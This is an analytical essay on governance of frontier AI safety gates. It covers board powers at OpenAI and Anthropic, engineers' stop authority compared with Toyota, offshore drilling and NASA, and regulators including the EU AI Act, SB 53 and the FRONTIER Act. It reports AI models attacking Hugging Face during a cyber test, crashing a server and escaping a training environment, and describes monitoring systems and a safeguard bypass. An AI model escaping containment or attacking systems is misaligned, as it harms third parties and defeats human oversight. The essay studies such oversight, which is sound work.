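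This has a clear safety advantage because public shareholders who dislike a costly delay can sell their shares but can't easily vote out the directors who approved it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can also overrule the LTBT, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left. The disadvantage, if this is right, is that the LTBT is weakest while Amodei and his co-founders are in charge, which is when it would need to overrule them. Mowshowitz also thinks the LTBT looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

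Critics suspected something similar well before the filing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. In October, loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. "Powerless" seems too strong for a body that elects most of the board and can veto some Risk Reports, but the trust can't be the final authority if the founders can overrule it with their employees' help.

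### When OpenAI's board dismissed its CEO

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used the strongest power a board has and dismissed Altman. In its announcement, the board accused him of not being consistently candid with the directors, but gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and to staff who wanted to follow. Altman returned as CEO five days after his dismissal, after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

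OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but this was of little use once the staff objected. An AI company depends on a fairly small number of people who can find work elsewhere within days. If OpenAI's staff had all left for Microsoft, the board would have kept control of a company that could no longer do much, and the staff would have continued building models outside the board's control. That might have been worse for safety than letting Altman return.

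This episode is strong evidence that a board can't count on removing a popular CEO, but much weaker evidence about whether it can hold back a model. The directors weren't enforcing a safety gate that a model had failed, and they asked employees to accept the loss of their leader with very little explanation. A board that delays a launch by a month because of a test result asks much less of employees and can show them the result. Many might even side with the board, given how many employees at the leading companies signed this summer's letter about slowing AI down. The SSC's two delays are consistent with this.

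The power to halt a release is connected to the power to dismiss the CEO, however. If a CEO ignores an order to halt, the board may have to threaten dismissal, and a CEO who expects the staff to rebel can ignore that threat too. OpenAI's nonprofit is in a stronger position now than it was in 2023, because California could go to court over a breach of the memorandum. A lawsuit would take far longer than a launch, but the prospect of one might make an executive reconsider.

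If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic's founders and employees will be able to overrule the LTBT under the company's own rules, without a revolt. This is arguably a more orderly version of what happened at OpenAI, since the founders would at least have to win over their employees. But employees who own shares in a listed company have a lot of money at stake in its launches.

Investors with few votes can also put pressure on a board. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. Zinner adds that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered financing to help pay for its use. A director thinking about a long halt would have to consider how a partner like that might react.

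### Duty, time and information

Even a board with clear legal powers may not use them well, and one common worry is that its directors have divided loyalties. In September, every director of OpenAI's nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI had promised to have a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, by late October, but had not yet named one. It had added two people to both boards, both of whom run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

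The overlap is less damaging in law than it looks, because under the mission-only rule a director's two duties should coincide on questions of safety. It may matter more in practice, because someone who spends most board meetings discussing revenue won't easily forget about it when the board discusses safety. OpenAI has agreed to train these directors on their duties every year, but one of the trainers is the company's own chief compliance officer.

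Anthropic has roughly the opposite problem. Its trustees are financially independent, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes their role as balancing the public's interests with those of stockholders. A company could, and probably should, combine OpenAI's stricter rule with overseers as independent as Anthropic's.

Another worry is that directors work part-time. Kolter also runs a university department, and the evidence on a model like Astra includes hundreds of test results and several expert investigations. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that OpenAI's nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Without such staff, the SSC has to rely largely on summaries written by people who work for the CEO.

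OpenAI's nonprofit board could quickly give the SSC its own analysts. Under the California memorandum, the company must provide the nonprofit with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is needed. It is uncertain whether the board wants the SSC to have its own analysts. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified at the Musk trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

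The hardest problem is keeping directors informed, because they can't reverse a decision they don't know about. Musk's lawyer alleged at the trial that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Musk's expert, asked to assume that this was true, said a board can't accept such conduct. The allegation may be wrong, but a board's right to reverse decisions would not prevent the kind of bypass it describes.

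The best reply is to give directors information that doesn't come through the CEO. Both companies have begun doing so. At OpenAI, Kolter can sit in on the company's board meetings, and the company promised the SSC regular contact with its safety and security teams. Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on reported violations of the RSP. OpenAI could go further with almost no extra effort by sending each SAG recommendation to the SSC at the same time as it goes to the CEO.

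None of this helps if the executives don't know what is happening either. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Its responders had linked suspicious activity by the models to the cybersecurity test on 27 June, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the SSC about these earlier warnings. Even if someone had, a committee of part-time directors could hardly have acted as quickly as the responders, who were already looking at the evidence.

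## The case for giving engineers the power to stop

The people watching a dangerous test or training run are usually best placed to stop it, because they see trouble first and can act before the CEO has heard about it. This is a strong argument for letting engineers stop work, but it doesn't show that they alone should grant waivers, which let a model go ahead despite a failed gate. Giving them that power needs a separate defence, because granting a waiver means accepting a risk on behalf of everyone else, while stopping a run mostly takes attention and technical knowledge.

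### Car factories and oil rigs

Toyota's factories have the best-known form of stop authority, a cord that runs along the assembly line. A worker who notices a fault pulls the cord, which lights a signal and calls a team leader while the line keeps moving. The line stops when the car reaches the end of that worker's station, unless the leader has dealt with the fault and cancelled the signal. So the worker doesn't have to prove that anything is wrong or persuade a manager to stop the line.

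In a 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Kentucky, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift on average, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Toyota accepts the interruptions because a fault is much cheaper to fix at once than after other parts have covered it.

The oil industry gives workers a more direct power, called stop-work authority. The US offshore regulator made it compulsory in 2013, three years after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. Anyone on an offshore facility may stop work or refuse a task that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, and the operator may not punish them for it. Whoever receives the order must comply immediately. Only the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility can restart the work,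 and the operator must document that decision.

AI developers should copy the restart rule, which lets many people stop work but makes one identifiable person responsible for resuming it. OpenAI's published rules don't require the company to disclose who cleared its largest run to restart in August.

The Deepwater Horizon also shows how stop authority can fail. BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, had told their workers that anyone could stop unsafe work. Nobody did on the day of the explosion, even though a pressure test had shown signs that the well wasn't sealed. Fear may have played some part. The presidential commission on the disaster cited a survey from a few weeks earlier in which nearly half of the crew members questioned felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But the more basic problem was that the people running the test accepted a harmless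 explanation for the readings, and people don't use their right to stop work when they think nothing is wrong.

OpenAI's responders seem to have made a similar mistake in June, when they advised that the cybersecurity test did not need to be stopped. A rule requiring them to stop unless they could show that the activity was harmless might have changed that advice, but a clearer right to stop probably would not have.

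### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted roughly that rule in August. Its monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity.

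If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it issues a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is false. The monitoring is required for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

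The best part of this rule is that it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the run. An engineer can pause a run without convincing a research director that the model is dangerous, as long as nobody can show that the alert is false.

Under the rule, a pause could still come an hour after the monitoring system first surfaces the activity, if the alert and the investigation each take the full 30 minutes. OpenAI also doesn't explain what happens if the research team calls an alert false and the security team disagrees, or who may restart the work after a pause.

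News reports made the rule sound stricter than it is. Nolan described an automatic pause, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the flagged process is "immediately halted". But OpenAI's text leaves the pause to people, who could be slow, distracted or reluctant to interrupt an expensive run.

By September at least one run did have an automatic shutdown, but it never triggered when an internal model got out of its restricted training environment on 20 September. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But nobody ended the run by hand until about two and a half hours later.

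It isn't clear from this account whether the alert had the highest priority, so staff may not have broken the 30-minute rule. If the rule applied, they missed its deadline by about two hours. Whoever acknowledged the alert may have assumed the machine had already ended the run. Engineers responding to an alert should therefore have the power to stop the work and be required to confirm that it has stopped.

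Nolan reports that Anthropic's monitoring tool blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and then alerts a human. This order seems better for a model that can do damage in seconds, because the engineer only has to decide whether to let the work continue. People still need the power to stop the work themselves, since a program can block only the kinds of behaviour it recognises.

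### How often AI staff stop things

There is decent public evidence that AI companies sometimes halt their own systems, though it rarely shows who ordered the halt. The clearest case is the long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from internal use this summer. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted on the blog thezvi, called it a "well loved system" and said that taking it down slowed the company's own acceleration. So OpenAI will sometimes stop a tool that its staff like and that speeds up their work. OpenAI restored limited access after building new tests and adding monitoring. Outsiders can't tell whether an engineer decided to pause the model or had to ask an executive.

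A common worry is that engineers would stop work too often. Even if each engineer rarely made a mistake, the mistakes would add up across hundreds of engineers, so a company that size could hardly let each of them stop any run on a hunch.

But the number of serious alerts seems to have been manageable so far. In *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, Ellis (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI system monitored tens of millions of internal coding agent sessions over five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts that needed human review, or six or seven a day, and many of those came from deliberate tests. It raised no alerts at its highest level.

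These figures suggest that a rule limited to the most serious alerts would interrupt very little. They don't show that the monitoring caught everything that should have led to a stop. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face later in the year, OpenAI was not yet applying this kind of monitoring to every run in which a model used tools.

Companies can also adjust a stop system that proves too sensitive. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI deliberately made the first controls on its long-running model conservative and later tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This is sensible, but each adjustment slightly changes a safety gate. The researchers whose work keeps stopping have the strongest reason to ask for adjustments, so someone who doesn't depend on that work should approve them.

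### Who should own waivers

The most serious proposal for giving engineers control of waivers came from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which examined the loss of the US space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

The shuttle's specifications didn't allow debris to hit it, but foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and managers had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem. In effect, they had reinterpreted a written safety requirement so that it no longer had any force. The shuttle programme had also granted more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and over a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

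The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to own the technical requirements, with sole power to grant waivers to them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. It would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This would have taken the power to waive, reinterpret or amend requirements away from the managers who wanted to launch. The board believed those managers had faced schedule pressure much like that before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

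NASA built a weaker version. In 2005 it made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, and he delegated the power to senior engineers called warrant holders. NASA soon replaced this with a system run through its field centres, with separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and health. Programme managers could no longer waive a technical requirement on their own, and engineers who disagreed with them could appeal up the hierarchy. But the final appeal went to NASA's administrator, who was also responsible for the schedule.

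An important test came in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and they chose not to appeal because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle were damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely.

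So the engineers never had full control over the decision, but they forced the administrator to overrule them openly, and they put their objections on record. This was an improvement on 2003, when managers turned down engineers' requests for images of Columbia's damaged wing while the shuttle was in orbit.

The shuttle's later safety record is weak evidence of whether the new system worked. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew, but it had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 67%.

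OpenAI could follow the Columbia board's advice by giving its Safety Advisory Group, which currently can only advise, the sole power to grant waivers. The group would have its own budget, and the CEO couldn't remove its members.

The strongest objection is that engineers see only part of what is at stake. A model that finds flaws in software could help attackers, but it could also help defenders repair those flaws first. Engineers can't weigh these effects just by knowing how the model behaves. An office that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful releases will also probably refuse too often. These problems matter a great deal for waivers but little for stops, since someone with a wider view can review a stop afterwards.

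For this reason, the Columbia proposal is a better argument for requiring engineers' consent to a waiver than for letting them grant one alone. Engineers are well qualified to judge whether a model has met a requirement, and an executive with a launch date shouldn't be able to declare that it has. But whether society should accept the risk of a model that has failed is mostly not an engineering question.

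### What staff can do without a veto

Most employees at AI companies have no formal power over a launch. They can report a problem internally, take it to the authorities or resign.

Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and protecting those who report them. In February 2026, the company added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible violations. The informal route should help junior staff, who may suspect a breach without being sure enough to accuse anyone. But employees can report only what the RSP forbids, and the RSP now leaves so much to the judgment of the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer that an engineer may think a launch is reckless and still have no violation to report.

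California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

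These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who works on training and notices something alarming, though other California laws protect employees more generally when they report illegal conduct. SB 53 protects people who disclose a danger, but it does not give them the power to stop a run. Monthly updates are also of little use when the run will finish in a week.

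Resignation is the last resort, and there have been several prominent ones this year. David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his departure in an Atlantic essay on 3 October. He argued that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

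Robinson blames the company's culture more than any missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. If he is right about the culture, a new stop rule would achieve less than intended, because staff who feel they must keep up with the launch schedule will hesitate to use it. But a rule that pauses work by default relies less on their courage, so his criticism is also a reason to prefer one.

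Resignations can draw attention to a problem. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit in September and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. His comments added to a wider debate in which Dario Amodei set out his plan for slower development, as Сизов (2026) recounts in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*.

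Resignations seem to have a much weaker effect on a company's habits. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in 2024, complaining that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Robinson made a similar complaint more than two years later. Each departure also removes someone who might have objected to the next launch.

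The threat of losing many people at once may do more. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argues that even more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused work in August. OpenAI's head of safety systems and three other senior people in safety or ethics had recently left, though Axios doesn't give their reasons. The threat of more departures gives staff some informal influence over executives, but they can't use it to stop a particular run on a particular night.

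### Careers and shares

A junior engineer who stops an expensive run still has to work with the people whose run it was. Two disputes at OpenAI may make that engineer more cautious. The company fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan to release AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Bot Mutiny also cites reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

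OpenAI may have had good grounds in both cases, but a nervous employee can't check the facts and may well assume the worst. A written promise of no retaliation helps a little. It would help more if the company told staff about stops that turned out to be unnecessary and made clear that nobody had suffered for them.

Many engineers also own shares in the company whose work they would be stopping. Some will still act against their financial interest. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped such terms. Few people would take the risk he took, and a system that depends on such people will often fail.

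Owning shares biases engineers towards going ahead, which is a bigger problem for waivers than for stops. A small group of shareholding engineers might approve waivers almost as readily as the CEO would, but a stop takes only one willing engineer. If ten engineers each had a 30% chance of halting a dangerous run and decided independently, the chance that at least one would halt it would be about 97%. Engineers who share a manager, a launch date and a falling share price won't be fully independent, so the real figure would be lower.

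## The case for a regulator with the final say

The two best reasons to let a government regulator overrule a company's decision about a gate are that the regulator can impose the same rule on every company in its territory on the same day, and that it earns nothing from a launch. Executives, directors and engineers can hold back only their own company's model. If they do, a rival may release a similar one a few weeks later, so the company loses money and the public may be no safer.

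Suppose, with invented figures, that five companies have each built a model that is too dangerous to release, and that each has a 90% chance of holding it back. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If a regulator also checks each planned release and stops 90% of the dangerous ones, that chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. This works even if the regulator is no wiser than the companies, as long as its mistakes are fairly independent of theirs. A regulator that mostly read the companies' own test reports would help much less.

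A regulator can also count harm that a company can ignore. In the earlier example of a $2 billion launch, an agency acting for the public should count all $5 billion of expected harm, and voters can punish the government if it doesn't. But a pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks would also harm people outside the US, who have no say in who runs the Commerce Department.

### What the companies' own staff asked for

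Employees of the leading companies have made part of this case. In their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they argue that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on ways to control how fast companies automate AI research. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter had 1,324 signatories by early August, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

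The signatories are asking for less than a regulator with the final say. They want the option to slow down, but they don't specify who should use it or what should trigger it. In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote more bluntly that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

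According to The AI Daily Brief, critics replied that the companies could in theory stop the work themselves. They also accused the signatories of being naive about China and of inviting regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

Companies would find it hard to stop voluntarily, because one that stops alone falls behind and those that agree to stop together may break competition law. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to pause together when a model fails its tests, treats antitrust law as a major obstacle. A government could require the same pause without that problem. The staff were asking the government for a way to slow down, but some lawmakers would still like the companies to go first. In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the labs to set up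 a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

China is a harder problem, because no US regulator can bind a Chinese developer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. This is probably right, but the American lead would still shrink to the extent that Chinese developers rely on their own research.

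No one has settled what pacing would involve, either. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try it fairly soon and worries that they will adopt a flawed mechanism because nobody has prepared a better one.

### What European and state law allows

The European Union has the clearest legal power to take a model off the market. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first evaluate the model under Article 92, and it can use independent experts to do so. It can also negotiate with the provider and turn any safety commitments the provider offers into binding obligations. These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. There seems to be no public case of the Commission using Article 93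 so far.

A provider that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, less than the $2 billion the hypothetical launch would earn. Most companies would probably comply anyway to avoid a long fight with the EU.

A bigger weakness is that Article 93 mainly covers models on the market. It gives the Commission no obvious way to halt a training run, and a recall achieves little once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Before release, the decision largely stays with the company. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, commit to go ahead only if the systemic risks are acceptable, but each company decides whether they are.

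California's SB 53 requires a developer that builds very large models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. If the developer breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't give officials the power to block a launch.

Whether an executive waiver is unlawful in California therefore depends on what the company has published. If its framework forbids a release without certain safeguards and allows no exceptions, a CEO who releases the model without them makes the company break the law. If the framework lets the CEO decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, the same release may be lawful. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they review safeguards before deployment, but lets them choose who makes the final decision. Companies therefore have an unfortunate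 incentive to write vague frameworks, because a strict one makes them more vulnerable to a lawsuit.

A company can also avoid a safety gate by reinterpreting its own rules. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also act autonomously over long periods, and acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

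SB 53 lets a developer change its framework without advance notice or anyone's approval. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company whose framework forbade a launch could apparently amend it on Monday, launch on Tuesday and publish both four weeks later. In the meantime, it couldn't claim to be following the old version, because the law prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance. An amendment also couldn't cure a violation that had already happened. But even if the company lost a case over the launch, a $1 million penalty would be trivial next to the revenue from a leading model.

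New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 also prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a company could not have escaped this ban by amending its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

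Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies this requirement as the bill's main difference from the California and New York laws. The audits should make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its framework, but an auditor who discovers a bad release months later can't undo it.

### Washington asks, then orders

No federal statute clearly gives a US agency the power to block a frontier model on safety grounds. The Trump administration still restricted models from two companies in June by sending one company a request and the other an order.

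Official US policy made early government access to models voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It tells officials to design a process through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licences or preclearance. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

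Officials finished the process by their August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The White House still hadn't published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what the government would do if it found a problem.

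Before this process existed, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The article describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI confirmed on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was releasing the model first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It added that this should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical cyber threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the government was in effect asking for a stricter gate than the company's.

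About 20 companies received early access to GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved them, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government who they were. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official disputed that the administration had approved the release, saying it didn't need approval.

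This is an awkward way to exercise power, because the government got a delay without having to state a legal standard or defend its evidence, and when the delay ended, it could deny having been in charge.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department issued a binding order requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department relied on export-control law, which Mayer Brown considers a novel use of its authority in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had previously advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

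The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could show how to exploit that one. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

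If Anthropic's account is right, this was a false alarm. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but it reports that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards found them extraordinarily strong. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

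### Two bills on blocking a model

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create such a process. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in committee in September. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that these orders could also restrict models that a company uses only internally.

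Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. The definition of catastrophic risk in the table's middle column comes from PolicyRisk, another tracking service.

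| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| What Commerce must find or prove | An imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control |
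| Who judges the proof | The Secretary | The court, without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators |
| Who examines the companies | Verifiers with a licence from Commerce | Evaluators who register with Commerce but need no licence |
| Effect on state law | Overrides many state rules on frontier AI | Does the same, and also prevents state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

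The two bills set nearly the same threshold for harm, but differ greatly in who has to be convinced it has been met. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act on the department's own assessment, while Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to make a detailed case to a judge, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

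Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A sensible judge might consider it anyway, but a law about catastrophic risk should require it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates. The promised changes concern the draft's effect on state law.

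Still, the June order gives Anthropic a good reason to want a judge involved. Commerce would probably have failed to prove, on the evidence it has published, that Fable 5 posed an imminent risk of mass harm. But having to prove its case to a judge would also slow Commerce down when the danger was real. Congress could let the Secretary block a model immediately for perhaps two weeks, and require a court to approve any longer block after weighing the harm on both sides. Courts already handle urgent disputes in a similar way, with short restraining orders followed by a fuller hearing.

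### Speed, expertise and capture

Slowness is a serious problem for a regulator that has to approve every model in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug about ten months after accepting it. A review that long would have kept OpenAI's GPT-5.6 off the market until spring 2027. Even a 90-day review would have taken longer than the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 becoming widely available and the release of its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

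Stopping a model can be much faster than approving one in advance. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling the models. So the complaint about slowness applies mostly to advance approval. Advance approval is probably still worth the delay when a company plans to publish a powerful model's weights, because nobody can reliably stop that model afterwards.

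A regulator also needs people who understand the models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal for mandatory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would therefore let models through. Blocking release until the centre finished its tests would be safer, but the same shortage of staff would then delay harmless models too.

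Experts help only if officials listen to them. The CAISI researchers who praised Fable 5's safeguards belong to the same department that sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to restrict the model. It is unclear whether anyone consulted them first. Anthropic wrote at the time that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

Regulators can fill some of their gaps in expertise by using private evaluators, but this makes capture more likely. Anthropic's draft lets companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

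The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, is more hopeful about competition among verifiers under the FRONTIER Act. It argues that developers will avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and that Commerce can take away the licence of any that do biased or shoddy work. But developers have much more reason to want a quick, cheap verifier than a strict one. Only the threat of losing their licence gives verifiers a reason to be strict, and that threat depends on Commerce noticing shoddy work. Congress could largely avoid this problem by having Commerce assign verifiers to developers and set the verifiers' fees.

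### A government that wants fewer limits

The government may want less caution than the companies, although the argument so far has assumed that it wants more. For example, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. In February Amodei wrote that officials had threatened to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

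In March the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

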